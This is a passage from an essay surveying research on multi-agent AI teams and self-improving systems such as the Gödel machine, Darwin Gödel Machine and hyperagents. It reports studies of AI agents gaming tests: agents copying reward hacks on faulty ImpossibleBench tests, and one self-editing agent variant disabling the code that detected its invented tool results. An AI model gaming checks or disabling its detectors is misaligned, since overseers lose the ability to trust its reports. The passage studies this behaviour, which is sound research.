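Teams often beat single agents simply because they use more computing power. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to remove this advantage. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, giving single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and limit on total rounds. The agents in a team worked separately, debated, took direction from an orchestrator, or combined debate with an orchestrator's direction.

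This table shows how the best and worst team designs did relative to a single agent.

| Task | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Software repair | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis suited teams because the agents could look into regulatory filings, news and other sources at the same time. The success rate rose from 35% with one agent to 63% with an orchestrated team.

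The Minecraft tasks required a series of steps that depended on one another. To make a stone wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. An orchestrated team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used much of its budget on messages.

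Adding agents also tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If this pattern holds, teams will be worthwhile on fewer tasks as models improve. But the pattern comes from a statistical model that explained only about 37% of the variation in results. The teams whose members worked separately also performed worse than they could have, because the system joined their answers without a vote or a check.

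*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with teams on questions that required combining several facts. It limited how much reasoning each system could write out, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, single agents averaged 41.8% and the best team design, a debate, averaged 38.8%. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, the averages were nearly equal, at 42.6% for single agents and 42.3% for the best team design.

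Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has available, and M the messages that team members make from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much information one thing carries about another. Messages can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. An agent that makes perfect use of C should therefore do at least as well as one that sees only M.

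Real agents don't make perfect use of the information they have. A large number contains all the information needed to find its factors, but a message listing the factors is much more useful to an agent with limited time. Tran and Kiela allow for this. They found that a team could outperform a single agent when the material was badly corrupted. When they replaced 70% of it with random tokens, a Qwen model did better as a team working in sequence than as a single agent.

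Teams also got some questions right that single agents got wrong. In one comparison using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a single agent answered 389 of 1,175 questions correctly and a team answered 337. But the team was right on 72 questions that the single agent missed. A perfect judge choosing between their answers would therefore have got 461 right, using about twice the budget.

A good team may do better than such a judge. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026) tested teams that learned from earlier collaborations how to divide up roles and share information. Across five mathematics and physics benchmarks, the teams averaged 66.7%, while their strongest member averaged 58.7% with the same amount of computing. A perfect judge choosing among the members' separate answers would have scored 59.0%, so the teams must have solved problems that no member solved alone. They gained most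 on tasks where they could tell correct reasoning from incorrect. Their members differed in strength, though, and copies of one model might gain less from working together.

Some teams fail to use their best member's knowledge. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams underperformed their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%, even when they knew which member was the expert. Members compromised instead of deferring to the expert, and larger teams compromised more. Copies of one model have no permanent expert, but one copy may find a crucial document and then fail to persuade the others.

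The best arrangement can also depend on the model. *WybeCoder* (2026) compared ways of writing programs that a computer can prove correct. Dividing the work into subgoals for several agents helped Gemini 3, but Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did better with a single agent working in sequence.

Many of the teams in these studies ran on models that had no training in teamwork. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would train agents to coordinate instead of relying on elaborate prompts. If they do, comparisons that used untrained teams may underestimate what later teams can do.

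### Several voices in one copy

A single agent can get some of the benefits of a team. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) replaces a team of specialists with one agent that has a library of skills. The agent performed almost as well as a team while using much less text and time. It did less well when the library contained many similar skills, because it had trouble choosing the right one.

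A single model may also learn to reason by arguing different sides of a question. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) examined the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model on 8,262 problems. The text often read like a conversation, with questions and answers, changes of viewpoint and disagreements. This was much less common in similar models without reasoning training, even after the researchers accounted for length. When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", another AI model identified seven voices in its reasoning. One voice proposed new wordings, and another objected when a proposal added ideas that were not in the original.

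To test whether this style helps, the researchers strengthened an activation pattern linked to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational pattern helped much less. The model also checked its results and abandoned failed approaches more often, so the gain may have come from the extra checking rather than from several voices.

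In another experiment, the researchers showed small models worked solutions to other problems, then trained them to solve the puzzle. Some models saw the solutions as dialogues and others as monologues. Partway through training, a Llama model that had seen dialogues reached 40% accuracy, while one that had seen monologues levelled off at about 18%. A Qwen model that had seen neither developed a conversational style by itself when rewarded for correct answers, and eventually caught up with the version trained on dialogues.

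These voices all come from one copy, so they share its weights and can read everything it has written. They may add variety, but they can't replace a reviewer who hasn't seen the earlier reasoning.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest success of a team of copies so far came in September 2026, when OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether smooth motion could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

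OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a system of agents that all ran on the same unreleased model. They could run code, read a stored version of the internet, and send messages within their group. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and succeeded about 88 hours after the first agents started. While working on the problem, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of output. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports OpenAI's estimate that the computing cost several million dollars.

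The team clearly saved time. 10,000 agents working for 88 hours do as much as one agent working for about a century. The result was also easy to check because a computer can verify a formal proof. Another OpenAI model took 17 hours to write the proof in the proof language Lean and verify it.

It is less clear how much the team's organisation contributed, because OpenAI did not report how a single agent, or separate agents, would have done on the same budget. The model was also new and much stronger than OpenAI's public models, and the company replaced it with a further trained version during the work.

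The agents also had help from people. OpenAI's researchers assigned different versions of the problem to different groups. After a team of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the researchers moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to other groups. The group that succeeded received this kind of guidance. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof also relied heavily on a method that mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed.

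### How cheating spreads

Communication within a team can spread bad ideas as well as good ones. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using programming problems from ImpossibleBench, each with one faulty test that an agent can pass only by cheating. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, about 80% of them instances of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

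When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, but in teams 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any of their teammates' work. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence telling them that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Each agent could then see its teammates' submissions in a shared record. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

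In one experiment, cheats spread between agents even though an AI reviewer rejected nearly all of them. The reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. The record contained a method that passed the test, even if it also included the reviewer's rejection.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. Warnings worked much less well when the record marked a cheat as accepted. In another experiment, 82% of warned agents cheated in that case, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

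This is a serious problem for teams that vote or check one another's work. Copies that would choose independently when working alone can start to make similar choices once they share a record, which brings them closer to the correlated case in the voting example.

Starting a fresh copy may make cheating less likely to carry over to new problems. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one accepted. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. This fits Shulman's idea that returning to a saved version limits drift.

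The results may not apply to every team. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites work by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

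### Does a team need a self-model?

Turchin lists self-modelling as a necessary condition for a self-improving AI, but most of the gains from running copies don't depend on it. An operator can start more copies, divide up the reading and send the results to a proof checker without any copy having a model of itself. In the Navier–Stokes project, OpenAI's researchers made many of the decisions about how to divide the agents and what to tell them.

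A self-model could be useful for predicting which errors the copies share. Sometimes a log of past results is enough. In the voting example, each copy is wrong 40% of the time, so two independent copies would both be wrong 16% of the time. If s is the share of questions on which they have a common source of error, then

both wrong = 0.4s + 0.16(1 − s)

If both were wrong on 28% of the questions in the log, s is 0.5. An outsider could do the same calculation. The log doesn't record the cause of the shared errors, though, which may simply be that some questions are harder than others.

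The log also doesn't help with a new question whose answer nobody knows. Suppose eleven copies of the invoice agent from the previous section all misread a German figure in the same way. Their unanimous vote looks reliable. An accurate self-model would include the agent's tendency to misread such figures, so the agent could send them to a separate tool instead of asking more copies.

Current models show little sign of this ability. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behavior, but this did not clearly help copies coordinate. Kaddour and colleagues had models review solutions written by their copies, and the reviewers were often confident that failed solutions had succeeded.

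A team that includes a different model can also get around shared errors without first identifying them. Turchin points out that different AIs fail in different ways and may find one another's mistakes. If copies share half their errors, replacing some of them with another model may help more than adding another hundred copies.

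## How can a system rewrite itself and know that the change is an improvement?

The fourth step of the argument is that a system can change itself and tell good changes from bad. It could prove in advance that a change will help, or try the change and measure the result. Researchers worked out the theory of the proof method two decades ago, but nearly all of today's self-editing systems try changes and measure the results.

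### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed formal statements that refer to themselves. Nobody has built a full version.

The program starts with two parts. One is an ordinary problem solver, which interacts with the outside world and may do so poorly. The other searches for proofs about the whole program, including the proof searcher. The machine also has a utility function, u, which is a formula for its goal. Typically, u is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life.

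The machine needs a description of itself to prove anything about itself. Schmidhuber provides one as a set of axioms, statements it may assume without proof. They describe how each instruction changes the computer's memory, what resources each action uses, how the environment may respond, and what earns a reward. They also include the starting program, which the recursion theorem makes possible without circularity.

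The machine can also learn about itself by reading its memory. A special instruction produces a theorem stating what some memory cells held at a particular moment. This fails for cells that change while the machine reads them, such as the counter that tracks the current instruction. The machine can sometimes work out the missing value from its code, but not always. Even with a complete description of its starting program, it cannot observe everything about its present state.

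The proof searcher tries out programs that write proofs. Each line of a proof has to be an axiom, a fact read from memory, or something that follows from earlier lines by a rule of logic, so every finished proof is valid. The searcher gives each proof-writing program w a starting probability, P(w), which is higher for shorter programs. In round i, it runs w for at most

2ⁱ × P(w) steps

so each program gets twice as long in every new round.

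Schmidhuber proves that this search takes at most a constant number of times longer than the best proof-writing program would take alone. But the constant can be enormous. Suppose P(w) halves with each extra bit of length, and the program we need is 50 bits long, which is about six characters of text. If that program takes a thousand steps to write its proof, the search could take about 10¹⁸ steps, or more than 30 years on a computer that performs a billion steps per second. The machine can replace its proof searcher with a faster one, but it must first use the slow one to find a proof that justifies the replacement.

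### What the machine has to prove

Before it switches to a new program, the machine must prove what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u(switch to the new program at time t) > u(keep running the current program at time t)

The time t is slightly in the future, because the machine needs a moment to check the proof and prepare the switch. If t has already passed when it finishes checking, it doesn't switch.

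If the machine keeps its current program, it also keeps searching for other rewrites, so the theorem compares the new program with everything the machine might gain by waiting. Suppose the machine earns one unit of reward a day, has 100 days left, and finds a rewrite that would earn two units a day. Suppose also that 20 more days of searching would lead it to a rewrite that earns three units a day. Waiting would then earn 20 + 240 = 260 units.

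If the first rewrite deletes the proof searcher, switching earns only 200 units, so the target theorem is false and a machine with true axioms will never prove it. If the rewrite keeps the searcher, the machine can switch now, still find the better rewrite on day 20, and earn 40 + 240 = 280 units. It may be able to prove that switching is better without knowing what it will find on day 20, since the new program can do everything the old one could.

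Schmidhuber calls each rewrite "globally optimal" because the machine will not accept a small gain that rules out a larger one later. The proof shows only that switching is worth more than waiting, given the machine's axioms and utility function, so the new program may not be the best one possible. If the axioms describe the environment wrongly, a rewrite can make the machine worse even if its proof is valid. The proof also has to cover whatever the successor later does to itself, which raises the problem of whether a system can rely on its successors.

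### Why there is no general test for improvement

The machine would not have to search for proofs if it had a general test that could take any two programs and always determine correctly whether the second was better. Rice's theorem rules out such a test. The theorem applies to properties that depend only on which output a program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

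The proof relies on Alan Turing's discovery that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Suppose we had a general test for improvement. Let p be our current program and b a program we know is better. To find out whether some unrelated program m ever finishes, we write a program, q, which runs m, ignores the result, and then does whatever b does.

If m finishes, q gives the same answers as b, so it is better than p. If m runs forever, q never answers anything, so it is worse than p. We could therefore find out whether m finishes by testing whether q is an improvement. Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every m, whether it finishes, so no general test for improvement can exist. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the introspection threshold, prove a similar result for their own self-improving programs and show that these programs are equivalent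 to the Gödel machine in a certain formal sense.

A machine can still recognise many particular improvements despite Rice's theorem. Schmidhuber points out that the theorem is about infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine will meet only a limited number of events in its lifetime. Some useful proofs are also short. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines is worth the time it takes to change the code. The machine only has to prove that making the change is better than not making it, not calculate how much reward the change will bring. It has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove from its axioms in the time available.

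The benefit of most useful changes to a modern AI system is much harder to prove. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding tools to a coding agent. A new testing tool that helps in one setup can confuse the agent in another. The effect depends on how developers trained the model and on the tasks it will face.

To prove that the tool will help, we would need axioms about the faults that users will ask the agent to fix, and nobody has such axioms. We would also have to derive how a network with billions of weights will respond to the tool's output. We could state the weights exactly, but in practice we have to run the network to learn what it does with the tool.

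### Testing instead of proving

A system that tests its changes needs some measure of success. Lenat's Eurisko, which rewrote its own rules of thumb in the 1980s, relied heavily on its user for this. According to Ren and colleagues, the user interpreted Eurisko's results and removed rules that had drifted in unproductive directions. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber developed a more automatic method called the success-story algorithm, which undoes a system's changes to itself if they don't lead to faster reward in the long run.

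The Darwin Gödel Machine is a growing archive of coding agents that can edit their own code. It uses programming benchmarks to judge whether a change is an improvement. The first agent consisted of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and a deliberately simple scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The agents can change the scaffold, but the model's weights stay fixed.

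Each cycle starts with the choice of a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the share of test tasks it solves and n is the number of working agents it has already produced. The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents that the search has neglected. For example, an agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working offspring gets a weight of 0.10. An agent that solves only 30% but has no offspring gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to become the parent.

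In the next stage, diagnosis, OpenAI's o1 reads the parent's code, the log of a task the parent failed, the repair it attempted and the test results. o1 then proposes one general improvement, written as a request to a programmer. An appendix identifies o1 as a separate model that does the diagnosis, although the main text of the paper describes the parent as analysing its own logs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available. o1 also sees the benchmark's tests, which are hidden from the agent while it works on a task.

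The parent then carries out the request on its own code, which produces a new agent. In one cycle, the request was for a more precise editing tool. The parent removed its command for overwriting whole files and added one that replaces a specific piece of text. The new command makes no change if that text is missing or appears more than once. The resulting agent became the ancestor of many later ones.

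Finally, the new agent is tested. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, it first attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents attempt 200 in total. Any agent that still works joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent. About half of the new agents on SWE-bench qualified.

After 80 cycles, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. A separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, raised the score on the full set of tasks from 14.2% to 30.7%. Another experiment was meant to stop agents from inventing the results of tools they had not used, but one variant gamed the measure by disabling the code that detected invented results.

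### What the archive and the self-editing contributed

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed. The Polyglot scores in this table come from the smaller set of tasks that guided the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
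| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, a bad change weakened the agent that had to make the next change, and the system had no earlier version to return to. The archive also helped because some good agents had mediocre ancestors. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents.

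Self-editing mattered too, though less. When the first agent made every change, the system still gained 19 percentage points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 when agents edited themselves. The other 11 points seem to have come from improved agents being better at carrying out changes.

Some of the total gain comes from the weakness of the first scaffold. An agent that has to write out a whole file to change one line will fail at tasks the underlying model could otherwise manage. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the first scaffold solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the best one solved 59.5%. But a change that greatly improves one model's results can be almost useless for another. The system developed its best Polyglot scaffold using o3-mini, and that scaffold hardly helped Claude models on the same benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, went from 32.0% to 33.3%.

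### How many tests are enough?

On Polyglot, the best agent scored 38.0% on the tasks that guided the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark. We should expect a drop like this when a system picks the highest of many noisy scores. Suppose 80 agents can each solve 20% of all possible tasks, and each takes a test of 60 tasks. The top scorer will probably solve about a third of its tasks by luck.

Testing the leading agents on more tasks, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does on SWE-bench, makes their scores more reliable. But to be reasonably confident that an agent that solves 52% of tasks is better than one that solves 50%, we would need to test each on about 5,000 separately chosen tasks. So when a self-improving system makes a long series of small changes, its test results often won't show whether it is getting better. A Gödel machine doesn't have this problem, because a proof can establish a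 small improvement as firmly as a large one.

Tests also measure performance only on the kind of task they contain. Since o1 had access to the hidden tests, it could have proposed changes that helped with those tasks alone. Zhang, Hu and colleagues looked through the agents' changes and found no sign of this. They also tried the best SWE-bench agent on Polyglot, where it scored 28.9%, about twice the first agent's score. This suggests most of what it had learned was useful for programming in general.

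### Making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents cannot change the instructions for the diagnosis, which people wrote specifically for coding. The system also relies on its tests requiring skills similar to those needed for self-improvement, because an agent that gets better at fixing software usually gets better at fixing itself. If the tests were about writing poetry, an agent that improved at them would not get better at editing its own code.

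In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this limitation. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the program. The meta agent can also edit itself, because it is part of the program. Its starting instruction is simply to modify any part of the code. It has access to the results of earlier versions and the number of cycles remaining.

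The researchers tested hyperagents on two tasks outside coding and ran the system five times. In one task, the agent read a research paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In the other, it wrote the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. It practised on rewards for walking, but the final test asked for a reward that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. These are the median scores on the final tests:

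| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 71% | 0.372 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0% | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine that people adapted to these tasks | 59% | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0% | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0% | 0.116 |

The scores of zero on paper decisions are misleading, since random guessing would get many accept-or-reject decisions right. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of the improvement was learning the format. The hyperagents' lead over the version that people had adapted was not statistically significant, but matching it without any adaptation by hand is still impressive. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a similar gain to the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

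The meta agents also developed methods that were not specific to any task. They added code to track scores from one version to the next, and a memory for conclusions and plans. In one run, the memory recorded that version 55 had the highest accuracy on paper decisions, at 63%, but rejected too many papers. Version 64 was more balanced and reached 61%. A later change overcorrected, and version 66 accepted 94% of papers, with only 52% accuracy. In response, the meta agent wrote clearer rules for rejection and set itself an accuracy target of 62% to 64%.

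These notes are a simple self-model that describes how the system behaves and what happened when it changed. The meta agent built them from test results, without needing introspection, and used them to decide what to do next.

### Does the ability to improve carry over?

To test whether the meta agents had learned something general, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took hyperagents from the earlier runs and had them improve a program for a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The meta agents could no longer edit themselves, so any advantage had to come from what they had already learned.

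After 50 cycles, the transferred hyperagents had raised grading accuracy from 0% to 63%. The original meta agent, working on the original task agent, typically made no improvement. When the two parts were transferred separately, the transferred meta agent gained 62 percentage points starting from the original task agent, while the original meta agent gained only 10 starting from a transferred task agent. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from the transferred meta agent's better procedure for making improvements.

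The gap is again partly due to formatting. The starting grader scored zero because its answers were in the wrong form, so a meta agent that fixed this would gain a lot at once. The advantage also shrank over 200 cycles of self-editing, when hyperagents that started with transferred skills reached 64% and those that started from scratch reached 61%, an insignificant difference. The earlier experience clearly gave the meta agents a head start, but it may not have raised the level they could eventually reach.

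The system gained much less when it started from a good grader that experts had designed, raising accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%.

### Judging descendants, evaluators and weights

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents that score well themselves, but a good agent doesn't always have good descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which other researchers introduced in 2025, tries to account for this. According to Zhang and colleagues, it estimates the long-term promise of an agent's whole line of descendants. Suppose one agent solves 40% of its tasks but every change so far has made it worse, while another solves 30% and has descendants that solve 45%. The system could reasonably choose the second agent. This is closer to Schmidhuber's target theorem, in which a rewrite's value also depends on everything that follows from it.

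A 2026 system called the Red Queen Gödel Machine develops its evaluators alongside its agents. It does this in separate periods so that the standard of success doesn't change too quickly. Changing the evaluator might help when an old test has become too easy for the agents, but it makes scores from different periods harder to compare.

All these systems edit code and don't change the model's weights. According to Ren and colleagues, systems that improve their own weights usually do so indirectly. The model produces answers, criticism or practice data, and a separate learning procedure uses them to adjust the weights. DeepSeek-R1, for example, learned from its own attempts at problems. A system called GENOME works more directly by applying evolutionary search to a small set of extra weights that modify the model's behaviour.

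Changing a model's weights is slower and more expensive than changing its scaffold, and harder to reverse, but it can improve how the model handles many kinds of task. It also requires less self-knowledge, because a learning procedure can adjust huge numbers of weights even when neither people nor the model can identify what each one does.

This table compares the main approaches.

| System | What may change | What stays fixed | What judges a change | What it uses to know itself |
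|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | All of its software | Hardware, clock and incoming data | A proof from its axioms | A full description of its hardware and starting code |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's scaffold | Weights, diagnosis instructions, choice of parents, tests | Coding benchmarks | Its code and failure logs, which another model interprets |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The coding agent's own code | The overall improvement procedure | The estimated promise of an agent's descendants | Records of how its descendants performed |
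| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | Weights, tests, number of cycles and, in the main experiments, choice of parents | Tests on each type of task | Its code, past scores and its own notes |
| Typical training on a model's own output | Weights | Scaffold and usually the learning procedure | Rewards, automatic checks or the model's own criticism | Examples of its own behaviour |

### How much comes from self-diagnosis?

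A self-model is supposed to help a system choose its changes, but these systems might gain just as much by trying many changes and keeping those that pass an outside test.

The experiments with the Darwin Gödel Machine suggest that diagnosis achieves little without a good search. The version with no archive still had o1 to read its failure logs and propose changes, but it gained only three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. The 11 points that depended on self-editing came from agents getting better at carrying out o1's proposals, not from better self-diagnosis, since o1 diagnosed the failures whether or not the agents edited themselves.

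The results with hyperagents suggest the opposite. When the meta agent stayed fixed, the system still had an archive and outside tests, but its median score on paper decisions remained at zero. Tests can only filter proposed changes, and the starting meta agent rarely proposed good ones. The meta agents that learned to propose better changes also kept notes on their past results. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues think these notes are why the agents' skills carried over to mathematics grading. This is plausible, but the meta agents had also changed in other ways, and the transfer experiment did not isolate the effect of the notes.

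This evidence suggests that much of the gain comes from outside tests and the freedom to return to earlier versions, and that knowledge of past failures makes the search more efficient. A system can get that knowledge without any special access to its own workings. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a separate model diagnosed the agent's failures from its code and logs, and the developers preferred that model to the one the agent runs on.

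These systems also use much simpler self-models than some researchers propose. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes an agent that keeps a permanent record of its abilities, limits, uncertainty and past changes, and consults it before acting and when deciding how to improve. The agent would estimate its abilities from test results, because Yang does not think a model's description of itself is trustworthy enough. Nobody has tested this design, so we don't know whether a more detailed self-model would lead to better changes.

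An experiment could help settle how much self-diagnosis contributes to the improvement. Researchers could run the same search three times, with the same number of cycles and the same tests, drawing the proposed changes from the agent's own failure logs in the first run, a different agent's logs in the second, and a general list of ways to improve coding agents in the third. If the agent's own logs led to clearly better results, self-diagnosis would be contributing to the improvement. If all three runs ended at about the same level, the improvement would come mostly from search.

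## Does self-improvement keep going or run out?

The fifth step of the argument is that an improved system has a better model of itself, so the cycle repeats. For this to continue, each round has to leave the system able to find another improvement, and the rounds can't become so slow that progress almost stops. Researchers have proposed several reasons why a system might get stuck, some about what is possible in principle and others about how quickly improvement gets harder.

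### The bootstrap fallacy

The AI researchers who dismissed unlimited self-improvement as the "bootstrap fallacy" were generalising from programs that had stalled. Hall accepts that those programs stalled but asks whether every possible program must. A computer that can carry out a few basic operations can run any program, given enough time and memory, and extra operations don't add to what it can compute. Similarly, Hall calls a learning system "universal" if it has reached a level from which it can keep improving itself without limit.

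One reason to doubt that such a level exists is that no known individual mind has improved itself without limit. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, but they will never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee. Humans learn quickly in childhood and then settle into a fairly stable understanding of the world.

Another reason for doubt is inductive bias, a learner's tendency to favour some explanations over others before it has seen any data. A program that assumes every relationship is a straight line can learn a line from two points but can never learn a curve. A program that considers every possible curve needs far more data. If fast learning always requires a strong bias, any learner quick enough to be useful will be limited in what it can learn.

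Evolution seems to have avoided this problem. It searches by making small changes to what already exists, much as Lenat's AM did, and Hall argues that it should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, there must be some way to keep the search manageable as structures become more complex, and programmers might be able to copy it. There is also a mathematical argument that improvement can continue. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction describes an ideal method that finds any regularity in any data. No computer can carry it out exactly, but there appears to be no barrier to better and better approximations.

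Hall finds the example of science most persuasive. Individual scientists forget things, die, and have trouble seeing past the assumptions of their time, yet science has repeatedly replaced its assumptions. This is good evidence that open-ended learning is possible. But science also had a growing number of people, new instruments and a constant supply of observations, so it doesn't show that a program could learn without limit by studying only itself.

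Running a program faster may not be enough either. Hall suggests that the average human mind could be just below the universal level, since research scientists seem to need an IQ of about 140. A sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might only get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might improve itself exponentially.

One part of the case against universality is out of date. Writing more code is the most obvious way for a program to extend its abilities, but research on automatic programming had largely died out by 2007. Language models have since revived it, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a laboratory where AI does most of the programming.

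### A chain of trusted successors must end

Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, proves that one idealised kind of self-improvement cannot go on forever. The proof covers "truthful" machines, which know only true things. A machine counts as knowing a fact if it would eventually list that fact when told to list everything it knows, so its speed doesn't matter.

The proof ranks these machines with a ladder of programs. At the bottom is a program that stops without printing anything. The next program prints the first one, the one after that prints the second, and so on. Another program prints all of these in turn, forever, and it ranks above every one of them. In general, a program is on the ladder if everything it prints is on the ladder, and it ranks just above everything it prints. The ranks are ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity:

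0, 1, 2, …, ω, ω + 1, …

The score of a machine X, written |X|, is the lowest rank above those of all the programs that X knows to be on the ladder. Recognising higher programs takes new mathematical ideas, so Alexander treats the score as a measure of one aspect of intelligence.

Suppose that machine X builds machine Y by itself. X knows Y's code and also knows that Y is truthful.

1. X can write a program, P, that prints every ladder program Y would ever list. X doesn't have to run P.
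2. Because X knows that Y is truthful, it knows that everything P prints is on the ladder. So X knows that P is on the ladder too.
3. P ranks just above everything Y would list, which is the definition of Y's score. So P's rank equals |Y|.
4. X's score is higher than the rank of any program it knows to be on the ladder, so |X| > |Y|.

Each machine in such a chain therefore scores lower than its creator. The scores are ordinals, which cannot keep falling forever, even from an infinite starting point, so the chain must end. For example, one step down from ω, the first infinite ordinal, leads to an ordinary number such as a million, which leaves at most a million more steps. The same reasoning applies to a machine that modifies itself, provided it knows in advance the new version's code and that the new version is truthful.

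Collaboration is the loophole. If two machines each write part of Y and keep it secret from the other, neither knows Y's full code. They can still trust Y if they trust each other, and the proof no longer implies that Y must score lower than they do. But this may only help for a while, because if one earlier machine built both of them and could work out Y's code and truthfulness from theirs, Y must score lower than that machine.

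The theorem allows Y to be much faster than X and better at practical problems. It also has little bearing on present AI systems, whose developers accept changes because of test results and don't know that the successor is truthful. The proof covers only what Y could work out without information from outside, but a machine that runs experiments can learn things that its creator could not have worked out from the machine's code.

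### Training on its own output

A more practical limit affects models that train on their own writing. If each generation trains only on the previous one's output, mistakes accumulate and rare material disappears. Researchers call this model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it with language models in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*.

For example, suppose a fact appears in 1% of documents, and each model learns from 100 documents that its predecessor wrote. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 mentions the fact. If that happens, the new model doesn't learn the fact, and later models can't learn it either.

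Keeping the earlier data largely solves this problem. Imagine a series of very simple models, each of which estimates an average from 100 numbers and then generates 100 new numbers around its estimate. If each model learns only from its predecessor's numbers, every generation adds a new error of about the same size. After 50 generations, the expected squared error is 50 times what it was after the first. If each model instead learns from all the numbers so far, including the original ones, new errors count for less and less. The expected squared error relative to the first generation is then

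1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

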